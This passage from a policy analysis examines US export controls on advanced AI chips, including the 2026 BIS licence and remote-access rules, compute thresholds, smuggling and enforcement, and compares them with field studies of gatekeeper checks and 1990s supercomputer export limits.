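*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is the only one of the four texts with conditions that depend directly on scarcity. Until January 2026, BIS by default refused licences to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

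Some of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the product and that no Chinese order will delay an American customer's order for any of the company's advanced chips, allowing for normal waiting times. A delayed Blackwell order could therefore block an H200 export even if H200s were plentiful. The exporter must also show that making chips for China will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.

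Under another condition, an exporter may ship to China and Macau combined no more than half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the chip first went on sale there. If American customers have received 600,000, for example, China and Macau can receive up to 300,000, or a third of the combined total.

Shortages and gluts affect the supply conditions and the cap differently. In a shortage, American customers want every chip they can get, so it is hard to certify that exports won't delay anyone. An exporter might argue that a wait of several months has become normal, and the rule doesn't define the term. In a glut, the supply conditions are easy to meet because no American is waiting. The cap stops growing once Americans stop buying, but it never shrinks because it counts all past sales. In the example, the exporter could still send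 China whatever remained of its 300,000 chips, and unsold stock would give it a strong reason to do so.

A glut therefore opens a legal route for Chinese purchases that a shortage can close, even if the rule stays the same. BIS would still decide each application and could refuse it for security reasons, but one of the main obstacles to a sale would be gone when the exporter most wanted to sell.

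The written rules for customer checks are the same in a compute glut or a shortage. The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures, which must keep military and other prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely. It must also give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips may not give the parameters of models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.

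The laboratory test is the most reliable of these checks, because the tester has no stake in the sale and can measure the chip. No independent party has to test the KYC procedures. BIS can verify what exporters tell it by any method it chooses, but a data centre in China would be difficult for American officials to inspect. BIS expected 100 more licence applications a year but only 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That is very little time to document American supply, security measures and every intended remote user, so either the estimate is wrong or BIS expects rather thin evidence.

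### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of the rental gap when it took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS made the supply of the chips depend on how the data centre would use them, rather than declaring that renting is an export.

A company needs a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to Chinese companies. The same applies if the compute is for companies from Macau or from the other countries under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5). In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoided learning the facts.

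A company falls under the rule if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so opening an office in Singapore does not exempt a subsidiary of a Beijing company. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must check for direct and indirect ownership or control. The rule also covers indirect access to compute, which matters for subletting because a data centre's contract may be with a Singaporean reseller whose only customer is Chinese.

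Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the limit as 12 million TPP at a single data centre or across data centres networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. A licence can also become necessary after delivery. For example, a data centre that bought its chips to serve Japanese customers would need a licence before moving too many of them to Chinese customers. The rule still applies to American chips inside a foreign-made server, because it has no exemption for products with only a small American component.

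Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". This threat, like Nvidia's own threats to withhold chips, is much weaker in a glut.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the shipments are reported. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. The exemption will probably push new capacity in these countries toward American hyperscalers, which would leave regulators with fewer and better-known owners to watch and help American companies at the expense of local ones.

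The limit on renting to Chinese companies exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows. A provider that relies on this exemption must know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is. The same GPUs can train a recommender system one week and a language model the next, which means many customers could claim the exemption for other work.

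The rule does not appear to cover data centres in the United States. It applies to exports and to later transfers abroad, and a chip that stays in Virginia has not been exported. The unfinished 2024 proposal would at least have required the provider to identify a Chinese company renting computing power there.

### How much computing power the limit allows

TPP uses whichever number format gives a chip its highest score and excludes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 12 million limit therefore allows 757 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96). The other figures below come from the same calculation with Nvidia's published speeds.

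| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Bit length | TPP | Most chips under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

The limit falls between two and three of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks. Using 200 GB300s for a year would cost a customer $19 million at about $11 per GPU-hour, a price in the lower part of the market in November 2026, so the limit still allows a substantial business.

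BIS's limit is too low for frontier training. At 40% of full speed in the 16-bit format common in training, 757 H100s would need almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The 200 GB300s would take 19 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, because their high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them. The limit is therefore stricter for training on the newest chips, perhaps unintentionally.

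A customer could try to rent just under the limit in many places. To match the 48,000 H100s in Heim and Egan's example, it would need 64 separate data centres. If it connected them to train one model, they would probably count as linked. But copies of a finished model can run independently, so a company could serve its users from 20 unconnected sites with 750 H100s each, and no single operator would see more than a twentieth of the total.

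It also matters whether the limit applies to each of a data centre's customers separately or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster writes of compute provided to "companies", while Wiley writes of compute provided to "an entity". One site could lawfully provide a total of 7,500 H100s to ten Chinese companies if the limit applied to each customer, but would be at ten times the limit if it applied to all of them together. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of aggregation to be central issues in the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

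### Reactions to the rule

Supporters see the rule as long overdue. In the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years". BIS argues more narrowly that the same restrictions should apply whether a Chinese company takes delivery of a chip or uses it over the internet. That is hard to dispute if the controls are meant to limit China's computing power, because a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one.

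Morrison Foerster mainly criticizes the rule's legal uncertainty. The firm says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. A provider that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions might now worry about its past contracts as well as its future ones. This may be one reason some chip sellers imposed blanket bans in November.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than the usual export-control experts, wrote the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen with a BIS rule. The Treasury's long experience of tracing hidden owners for financial sanctions could be an advantage, but BIS will have to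 interpret and enforce a text that others drafted.

### Megaspeed and the difference between renting and smuggling

The rule appeared during a scandal over Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. According to Stan, American officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the company as suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products and that the Commerce Department was investigating its links to China. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips.

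The allegations are legally very different. Moving restricted chips into China without a licence was illegal throughout this period. Renting out chips that stayed in Southeast Asia was probably legal until 19 November 2026, at least if the customers were ordinary companies. If Megaspeed's real parent were Chinese, its suppliers would have needed a licence to sell it the chips, wherever it put them. An investigator therefore has to establish where the chips are, who uses them and who ultimately owns the company. A good customer check would have to establish the last two before the sale.

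The case also shows that a chip shortage gives little protection against a buyer with enough money. While Megaspeed was buying, smaller companies sometimes waited months for chips, but Megaspeed could spend $2 billion and got its deliveries.

Smuggling is harder to measure than renting because nobody involved wants to leave records. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the total from press reports, online advertisements and other indirect signs. Even so, the estimate suggests that smuggling was unlikely to be trivial.

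Courts have confirmed only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or a little over 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Servers with eight B200s were selling there for about 50% more than in the United States. Compute was relatively easy to rent at the time, so most of this premium probably came from the ban rather than a general shortage. The premium also supports the refusal model's assumption that barred customers will pay extra. The black-market price of B300 racks in 2026 is harder to interpret, because the shortage had raised legal prices too.

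### Who enforces the rules

BIS is small for the job. In 2025 it reportedly had one export control officer to cover all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region with many of the data centres that now matter most. The November rule adds licence applications for five countries, ownership questions about thousands of possible customers, and a deadline only three months away. The rule makes exporters and data centres do the checking, so the bureau mainly has to catch those who check badly or lie.

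The available fines are large but may not be large enough to deter violations in a glut. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. In the refusal model, a provider with 1,000 idle GPUs lost $10.5 million by refusing a one-year contract worth $17.5 million. If the fine were twice the contract, or $35 million, refusing would be cheaper only if the provider expected at least a 30% chance of being caught. Officials could seek a higher fine by basing it on the price of the chips instead. They can also seek prison sentences of up to 20 years for deliberate violations and cut a company off from American technology.

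The United States has also threatened to penalise countries whose governments tolerate evasion. BIS will look for such governments and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. This threat does not depend on rents, and it gives Malaysia or Thailand a reason to police local providers that BIS lacks the staff to visit. But it could also make those governments less willing to share information about violations they discover.

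### How the shortage and the rule affected each other

SemiAnalysis estimates that the November rule freed about 300 megawatts of capacity. If filled with GB300s, that capacity would provide 720 times the computing power the rule allows without a licence. Chinese companies had therefore secured a large amount of foreign capacity during the tightest market since 2023.

These rentals are the clearest evidence that a shortage does not by itself keep restricted companies out. Sellers chose customers by prepayment, contract length and credit, and large Chinese technology companies do well on all three. But most of the rentals were legal, so the providers generally had no duty to refuse them. The episode shows that Chinese companies could outbid others for scarce compute, but not how many providers would have broken a law to serve them.

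The weeks since the rule took effect provide a little evidence on that. Data centres had 90 days to apply for licences, yet some in Asia were already looking for American tenants in November. The refusal model predicts such quick compliance in a shortage. Nobody knows yet how many providers kept their Chinese customers under another name. Regulators have no comparable episode from a glut, because no binding rule existed during the loose market of 2025.

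The rule also freed up cloud capacity, although it depends on a tight market. Even at 300 megawatts of GB300s, the freed capacity would be less than 1% of the year's AI chip shipments, by JPMorgan's estimate. But most new chips go straight into long contracts, and the freed capacity was about half as large as what Nvidia's programme with smaller cloud companies is adding. A provider in Malaysia that has lost its main tenants will find the next customer with an unclear owner more attractive than it would have in October.

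Chinese companies still want compute. They can rent below the limit, claim the recommender exemption, use Chinese chips, pay smugglers, or ask an American exporter to apply for a licence to sell them H200s. The last option is difficult during the shortage because of the supply conditions in the January rule. If a glut comes in 2027, legal purchases will become easier, and Asian providers will have more idle chips and less fear of losing supplies. Both American rules now in force would then be weaker, even if their wording stayed the same.

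### Customer checks in other countries

India has a broader record-keeping duty than any the United States has adopted. Since 2022 its cybersecurity agency has required data centres, cloud companies and virtual private network (VPN) providers to keep for at least five years their customers' verified names and addresses, ownership structure and reason for hiring the service. The duty has no compute threshold, so it covers a small website as well as a large GPU cluster. It mainly serves cybercrime investigations and does not specify which customers providers must refuse.

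Several large VPN companies responded by removing their servers from India while continuing to serve Indian customers from abroad. That supports the warning that strict checks in one country will drive business to another. But VPN companies sell privacy and can move a rented server in a day. The owner of a 50-megawatt data centre cannot move it, though a tenant can choose a different country for its next contract.

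China requires users of many internet services to register under their real names, and its cloud companies verify customers' identities. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to give notice before exporting or transshipping American AI chips, but this rule does not cover people who use the chips remotely. The EU's AI Act puts its duties for large training runs on the model's developer and does not require the cloud company to identify that developer.

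Allison and Triolo suggested a multilateral system in which AI developers report to their own governments, governments share selected information with each other, and cloud companies confirm that the reports exist. French AI experts had already warned that reporting to Washington could expose trade secrets and reinforce American dominance. A shared system would also leave customers fewer places to avoid reporting during a compute glut. But it would have to include the countries where unrented chips accumulate. After November 2026, some of those countries are in Southeast Asia, where local providers have just lost customers because of an American rule.

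## Field studies of gatekeepers who compete for customers

Current US rules leave most of the checking to companies that earn money from the customers they check. Researchers have done little to measure whether cloud providers check less carefully when they have spare chips. But garages, credit-rating agencies, company-formation agents and pollution auditors have long had the same conflict of interest, and large studies have recorded how they behave.

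### More rivals, more lenient checks

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't offer discounts, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. A satisfied driver may come back for repairs, which are worth far more than the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

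Researchers analysed 28 million car tests by 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles. After adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year, the pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival. Because only 7% of cars failed, each additional rival was associated with a little over 1% fewer failures. The difference was roughly three times as large for the first rival as for the average one.

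Two comparisons make cheating the likely explanation. The 442 garages that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Pass rates rose with the number of rivals only for cars built before 2001, on which cheating was easier because the test rules were looser. Other explanations are possible, since garages choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues accept that their results don't definitively show cause and effect.

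New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones, but new garages without rivals were stricter than established ones. On these estimates, a new garage became more lenient than an established one only when it had at least five rivals within 0.2 miles. Being new is therefore a poor reason, on its own, to distrust a compute provider such as a neocloud.

Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay, and investors use the rating for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until Fitch, a smaller agency, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and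 Milbourn, 2011) compares those industries.

The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch was stronger. For a rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share, about one company in five moved up a step on the rating scale, or one in nine in a comparison of the same companies over time. The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch was weak, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch was strong.

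Competition can have the opposite effect. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which the arrival of a second agency improved the content of insurance companies' ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which companies under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had fewer injuries. Companies that misbehaved went on to lose ground in the market, but only if they had serious competitors. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market of many small firms can resist misconduct if each firm responds to new rivals by specialising in a niche.

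The effect of competition depends largely on who gains from the misconduct. A driver with a high-polluting car wants a lenient garage, and a barred customer wants a lenient cloud provider, so neither will leave because the checks are poor. Competition would protect the checks only if enough lawful customers avoided providers with a bad reputation. Some might, especially companies that worry about the security of their own models. A provider could market itself on strict checks, but it would have to fill its data centre without the customers it turned away.

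### How well identity checks work

Company-formation agents, who set up companies for clients, do the checks most similar to a cloud provider's customer checks. International standards require that the authorities be able to find the real owner of each company, so in practice the agent has to ask for proof of identity.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents who form companies for customers ask them for identification. Their team posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted to form a company, and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries asking which documents the consultants would need. The team randomly assigned several versions of the email to measure how the wording changed the replies. Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identification at all.

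Agents in tax havens checked identity much more reliably than agents in rich countries. A customer would have had to approach about 25 agents in a tax haven before one offered a company without asking for any identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. Several countries that regulate their agents had nearly perfect records, while the United States, which did not license agents, was among the worst. Good supervision can therefore make identity checks work, even in places that compete for foreign business.

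Reminding agents of the international rules made no measurable difference. But when the email to American agents mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service, which they already feared, enforces disclosure rules, the share who offered a company without requiring identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%.

One version of the email offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The international results, as shares of all emails sent, were:

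| Agent's response | Ordinary email | Offer to pay extra |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for certified identification | 18.9% | 14.2% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 16.5% | 17.6% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 12.3% |
| Did not reply | 44.9% | 49.9% |

*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) summarises this as evidence that offering a premium reduced compliance. Fewer agents asked for certified documents, a statistically significant change. But slightly fewer agents asked for no identification, when more should have done so if the money had simply bought leniency. Some agents may have lowered their standards while others took the offer as a warning and didn't reply. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the refusal-cost model's assumption that a premium buys access.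 The sums were also small, since a shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.

A decade of stricter rules brought no visible overall improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round of more than 5,400 emails in 2020 and 2021. The share of emails that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, while requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals did improve, rising from 10.5% to 14.5%. The comparison is tentative because the second round covered a different and larger set of agents.

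These experiments did not measure how many rivals an agent had or how much it needed the work. The team also never bought a company in the first round, so some agents might have asked for documents later, before completing a sale. Even so, the results are a reason for concern about cloud rules that rely on company papers. A provider can confirm that a customer's company exists without learning who owns it, because the agent who formed the company may never have asked.

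### Rivals and idle capacity

A compute glut would probably bring both more sellers and more idle chips, but in the refusal-cost model only the idle chips make it expensive to refuse a customer. A provider with a waiting list loses nothing by turning away a customer who would pay the market rent, however many rivals it has.

Most of this evidence concerns the number of rivals. A garage can usually fit in another car, and an agent can register another company at almost no cost, so both nearly always lose income when they lose a customer. Their markets resemble a cloud market with spare capacity. The garage study indicates the effect of more rivals under those conditions, but it provides little evidence about providers that are fully booked.

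Bennett and colleagues consider whether capacity could explain their results instead. A garage without rivals might keep few staff and let queues form, leaving its mechanics no time to help a car pass, whether honestly or by cheating. They think this is unlikely to explain much, because one common way of cheating was quick and because pass rates kept rising as the number of rivals grew well past one. At a cloud company, by contrast, careful checks take time that careless ones don't, so a shortage could weaken checks by overloading staff, even while it removes the financial reason to accept a suspicious customer.

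The credit-rating study comes closest to separating the effect of competition from the effect of a slump. Ratings became less accurate while the agencies had plenty of work. Moody's revenue grew almost fivefold between 1997 and 2007, although much of that growth came from products outside the study. Fitch's gains in an industry were also unrelated to that industry's demand for debt. By analogy, the arrival of more than 100 neoclouds could have weakened customer checks before any chips stood idle.

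Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely reason. An agency gives honest ratings today to protect its future profits, and a new competitor reduces those profits. They add that a temporary boom could increase the temptation to cheat, because current profits are then large relative to future ones. The same reasoning applies to a compute shortage that many providers expect to end. A neocloud that can charge $10 an hour now and fears the price will fall to $3 in two years has less future income to protect by being careful.

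Researchers could adapt the agents' experiment to separate the two effects. They could pose as invented customers and approach the same GPU providers in months when compute is scarce and months when it is plentiful, randomly varying how risky the customers appear and recording each provider's unrented capacity. If a provider's checks changed while its number of rivals stayed the same, idle capacity would be the likely cause. Providers would have to share their occupancy figures, or a regulator would have to make them do so.

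### Differences between these trades and the cloud

Cloud contracts are far fewer and larger than emissions tests, so a regulator can review every large contract. But each refusal also costs the provider much more. Losing one driver barely affects a garage's income, while a neocloud with ten equally large tenants would lose a tenth of its income by refusing one.

Cloud companies can cut their prices, which New York's garages could not. A provider that can fill its racks with lawful customers by charging less has less need to attract customers through lenient checks. Providers lose this option as rents approach running costs, so the garage study is probably a better guide to a deep glut than to a mild one. In the refusal-cost model, a provider has less reason to be lenient in a deep glut, because it earns little from any customer. But the garages hoped to earn money later from repairs, and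 a provider might similarly accept a poor deal now to keep a customer until rents recover.

Cloud providers also face different penalties from garages. New York carried out nearly 7,000 garage audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, yet garages with more rivals were still more lenient. The penalties under American export law are much heavier, though few inspectors abroad enforce it. Garages also had no supplier like Nvidia. In a shortage, its threat to withhold chips could make cloud providers' checks stricter than garage inspections.

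More competition would probably weaken checks on small and medium-sized cloud contracts, as it seems to have done in car testing. The size of the effect is unknown. For the few largest contracts, which attract attention from lenders, chip suppliers and governments, even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

### A checker whom the customer cannot choose

The most encouraging evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must pay a private auditor to measure their emissions each year. The system had strong formal safeguards: auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificate for false reports. But the plants chose their auditors and drove the average price down to about 24,000 rupees, although an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.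 Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system, in which each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, and independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

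Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do so. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully when the plant had not chosen them, which suggests that the improvement came from better incentives rather than more honest firms. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

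The trial tested all the changes as one package, so Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, better-paid auditors could still take bribes if no one repeated their measurements, and repeat measurements would do less good if lenient auditors still won more customers. The trial lasted only two years. Roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system.

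A cloud customer is in the plant's position, and the provider is in the auditor's. A similar reform would take the identity check away from the provider. Customers who wanted more than a set amount of compute would apply to a public body, which would randomly assign a certified checker and pay them from a common fund. Providers could rent large clusters only to customers who had passed. Providers with unused capacity would then have no influence over how closely their prospective customers were checked.

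The fund could be inexpensive. A levy of one cent per GPU-hour on 1,000 GPUs would raise $87,600 a year, enough for 19 reviews at $4,500 each, the highest figure in the bank survey that critics of the 2024 proposal cited. A fixed hourly levy would be safer than a percentage of revenue, which would shrink as rents fell, when independent checks would be most useful. The levy would also be easier to introduce while rents are high.

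Repeat checks would need to be adapted because a well-disguised shell company might fool both the first checker and the second, whereas a second engineer can measure a chimney again. The public body could include invented applicants whose true owners it knows, and pay checkers partly by how many they identify. This would also discourage the "tick-box" habits that the president of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body on money laundering, criticized in a speech that Findley and colleagues quote. A fixed list of required evidence would still help, since New York's garages responded to competition only where the test rules left them room to cheat.

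An independent checker who vets customers at the start of a contract would not see what they did afterwards. A customer could pass honestly and then sublet to someone who would have failed, and the provider would usually be the first to notice. In a glut, the provider would have the same reason to keep quiet about an existing customer as it had to accept a doubtful new one. The public body would therefore also need to inspect providers' usage records at random. Neither the checks nor the inspections would cover data centres in countries outside the scheme.

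## Export limits on supercomputers in the 1990s

The United States has used a fixed amount of computing power as a legal limit before. From 1991 to 2006, anyone exporting a fast computer to a country such as China or Russia had to compare its rated speed with a number set by the government. Ordinary computers kept catching up with that number, so officials raised it almost a thousandfold in eight years. This history shows that cheap computing can make a fixed limit outdated, although this limit applied to sales of machines rather than to the work people did on them.

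### How the limit worked

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main suppliers of supercomputers, agreed to control exports of the ten or so fastest models, which they listed by name. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) reports that manufacturers found the unpublished terms arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 MTOPS.

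MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit of a measure called composite theoretical performance. The rating took the number of operations a processor could perform each second and multiplied it by 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96), where word length is the number of bits the processor handled at once. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, and a 32-bit operation counted as two thirds. A processor that did 300 million 32-bit operations a second rated 200 MTOPS, just above the 1991 limit.

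Officials could calculate the rating from the hardware alone, without knowing what software the buyer would run. But the rating took little account of how quickly a computer moved data between its memory and processors. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), experts who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

An exporter whose computer exceeded the limit needed a licence from the Commerce Department, and other departments could review the application. Sales to sensitive destinations could require safeguards, such as 24-hour surveillance, software that audited the computer's activity, and limits on who could use it. American officials were supposed to visit exported computers to check that buyers followed the licence conditions. In China, where the government decided when visits could happen, more than 700 checks were outstanding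 in early 2002, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

From 1996 the limit also depended on the customer. The government sorted countries into four tiers, and the third included China, Russia, India and Israel. Without a licence, exporters could sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in third-tier countries, but only up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers. Exporters had to work out whether a buyer was civilian or military, which GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls* describes as particularly difficult in China. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* describes how several machines went to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence in 1997.

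Congress then made exporters notify the Commerce Department before such sales and gave officials ten days to object. *Concerns Over High Performance*, a House report, cites a Defense Department study that found a weakness in this procedure: officials assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it. A new shell company might therefore have passed more easily than a laboratory with a known history.

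### The limit and the machines on sale

The 1991 and 1994 figures below defined a supercomputer. The later ones are the levels above which sales to third-tier countries needed a licence.

| Date | Limit | Computers available around that time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Some workstations soon exceeded the limit |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in readily available machines by mid-1995 |
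| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers | Forecast of 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers | About 70,000 MTOPS in clusters of ordinary parts |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 3,000–4,000 MTOPS in the fastest mass-market processor; 26,000 MTOPS expected in eight-processor computers by early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Clusters still at about 70,000 MTOPS or more |
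| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Nearly 190,000 MTOPS in a 32-processor server from one manufacturer |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, under a new measure | – |

Officials also raised the limit in July 1999, to a level between the 1996 and February 2000 figures. From 1994 to 2002, the limit doubled about every 14 months on average.

Most of the sevenfold rise in the limit, from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, came from putting more processors in one machine, not from faster chips. In August 2000, officials expected a processor of 6,100 MTOPS to go on sale that autumn. The January 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS was meant to match a server with 32 processors, which works out at about 5,900 MTOPS each.

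The legal process was slower than the market. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a Commerce Department report, notes that a waiting period set by Congress delayed part of the August 2000 change. Exporters had to keep notifying officials of sales above 12,500 MTOPS until 26 February 2001, when the notification threshold rose to 28,000. By then the president had announced the next increase in the licence limit.

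### When a limit makes sense

Goodman and Wolcott proposed a test for setting export limits on computer speed. A limit can work only if some dangerous uses require a fast computer, some countries are able to pursue those uses, and governments can control the sale of such computers. The limit must then lie between the computing power anyone can readily buy and the power that dangerous uses need. A lower limit burdens sellers without keeping machines from a determined buyer, and a higher one allows the sale of machines fast enough for a dangerous use.

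Goodman and colleagues estimated both ends of this range in 1995. For the lower end, they judged how controllable computers were from factors such as their size, the number sold, the number of manufacturers and dealers, and how easily an owner could add processors. They concluded that machines of 4,000–5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control. For the upper end, they asked practitioners for the smallest computer that could do their work. One group of weapons research and design tasks began at around 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at around 10,000.

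A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS passed the test in 1995, but Goodman and colleagues expected the uncontrollable level to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On those figures, controls would stop working for the first group of uses within about two years and for the second by 2000. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing power that a given task needed. Only new military uses that needed more computing power could preserve a range of limits that passed the test.

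The 1996 rules only partly followed this advice. The civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS was defensible at first, but the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers was below the uncontrollable level from the start. Goodman and colleagues wanted a review at least once a year, but the government left both limits unchanged for three and a half years. In May 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, acknowledged that the 1995 study had correctly predicted that machines above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997.

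Goodman, Wolcott and Homer repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". High-performance computing had many military uses, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern, and impossible without a computer whose export could be controlled.

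The test depends on evidence that governments often lack. GAO criticised the 1995 study for offering too little evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and for not examining what particular countries could do with them. The government was partly to blame for the second gap. The researchers "received few answers" when they asked security agencies in 1998 which countries could use fast computers for which purposes.

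### Cheap processors and linked computers

In the 1980s supercomputers were rare, only a few manufacturers made them, and owners usually needed the manufacturer's help to run them. By 1998, according to the Bureau of Export Administration, buyers could get new and used high-performance systems by mail order. They could also expand many of these systems after delivery. An exporter needed no licence to ship a computer with one processor and three empty slots, and the buyer could later fill the slots with processors that needed no licence either.

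Clusters were a bigger problem, because ordinary computers linked by a network could work together on one task even though each was far below the limit. By 2000, clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of that August. An analysis by Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found that linking the computers added only 10–30% to their cost. The software for this was widely available, some of it free online. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, one of the countries the limit was meant to restrict.

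But a cluster was not always a good substitute for a supercomputer. Livermore estimated that commercial clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. Clusters also took more labour to run, and some tasks could not be divided among many machines. Defense Department officials still disagreed in 2002 about whether clusters had made the controls useless.

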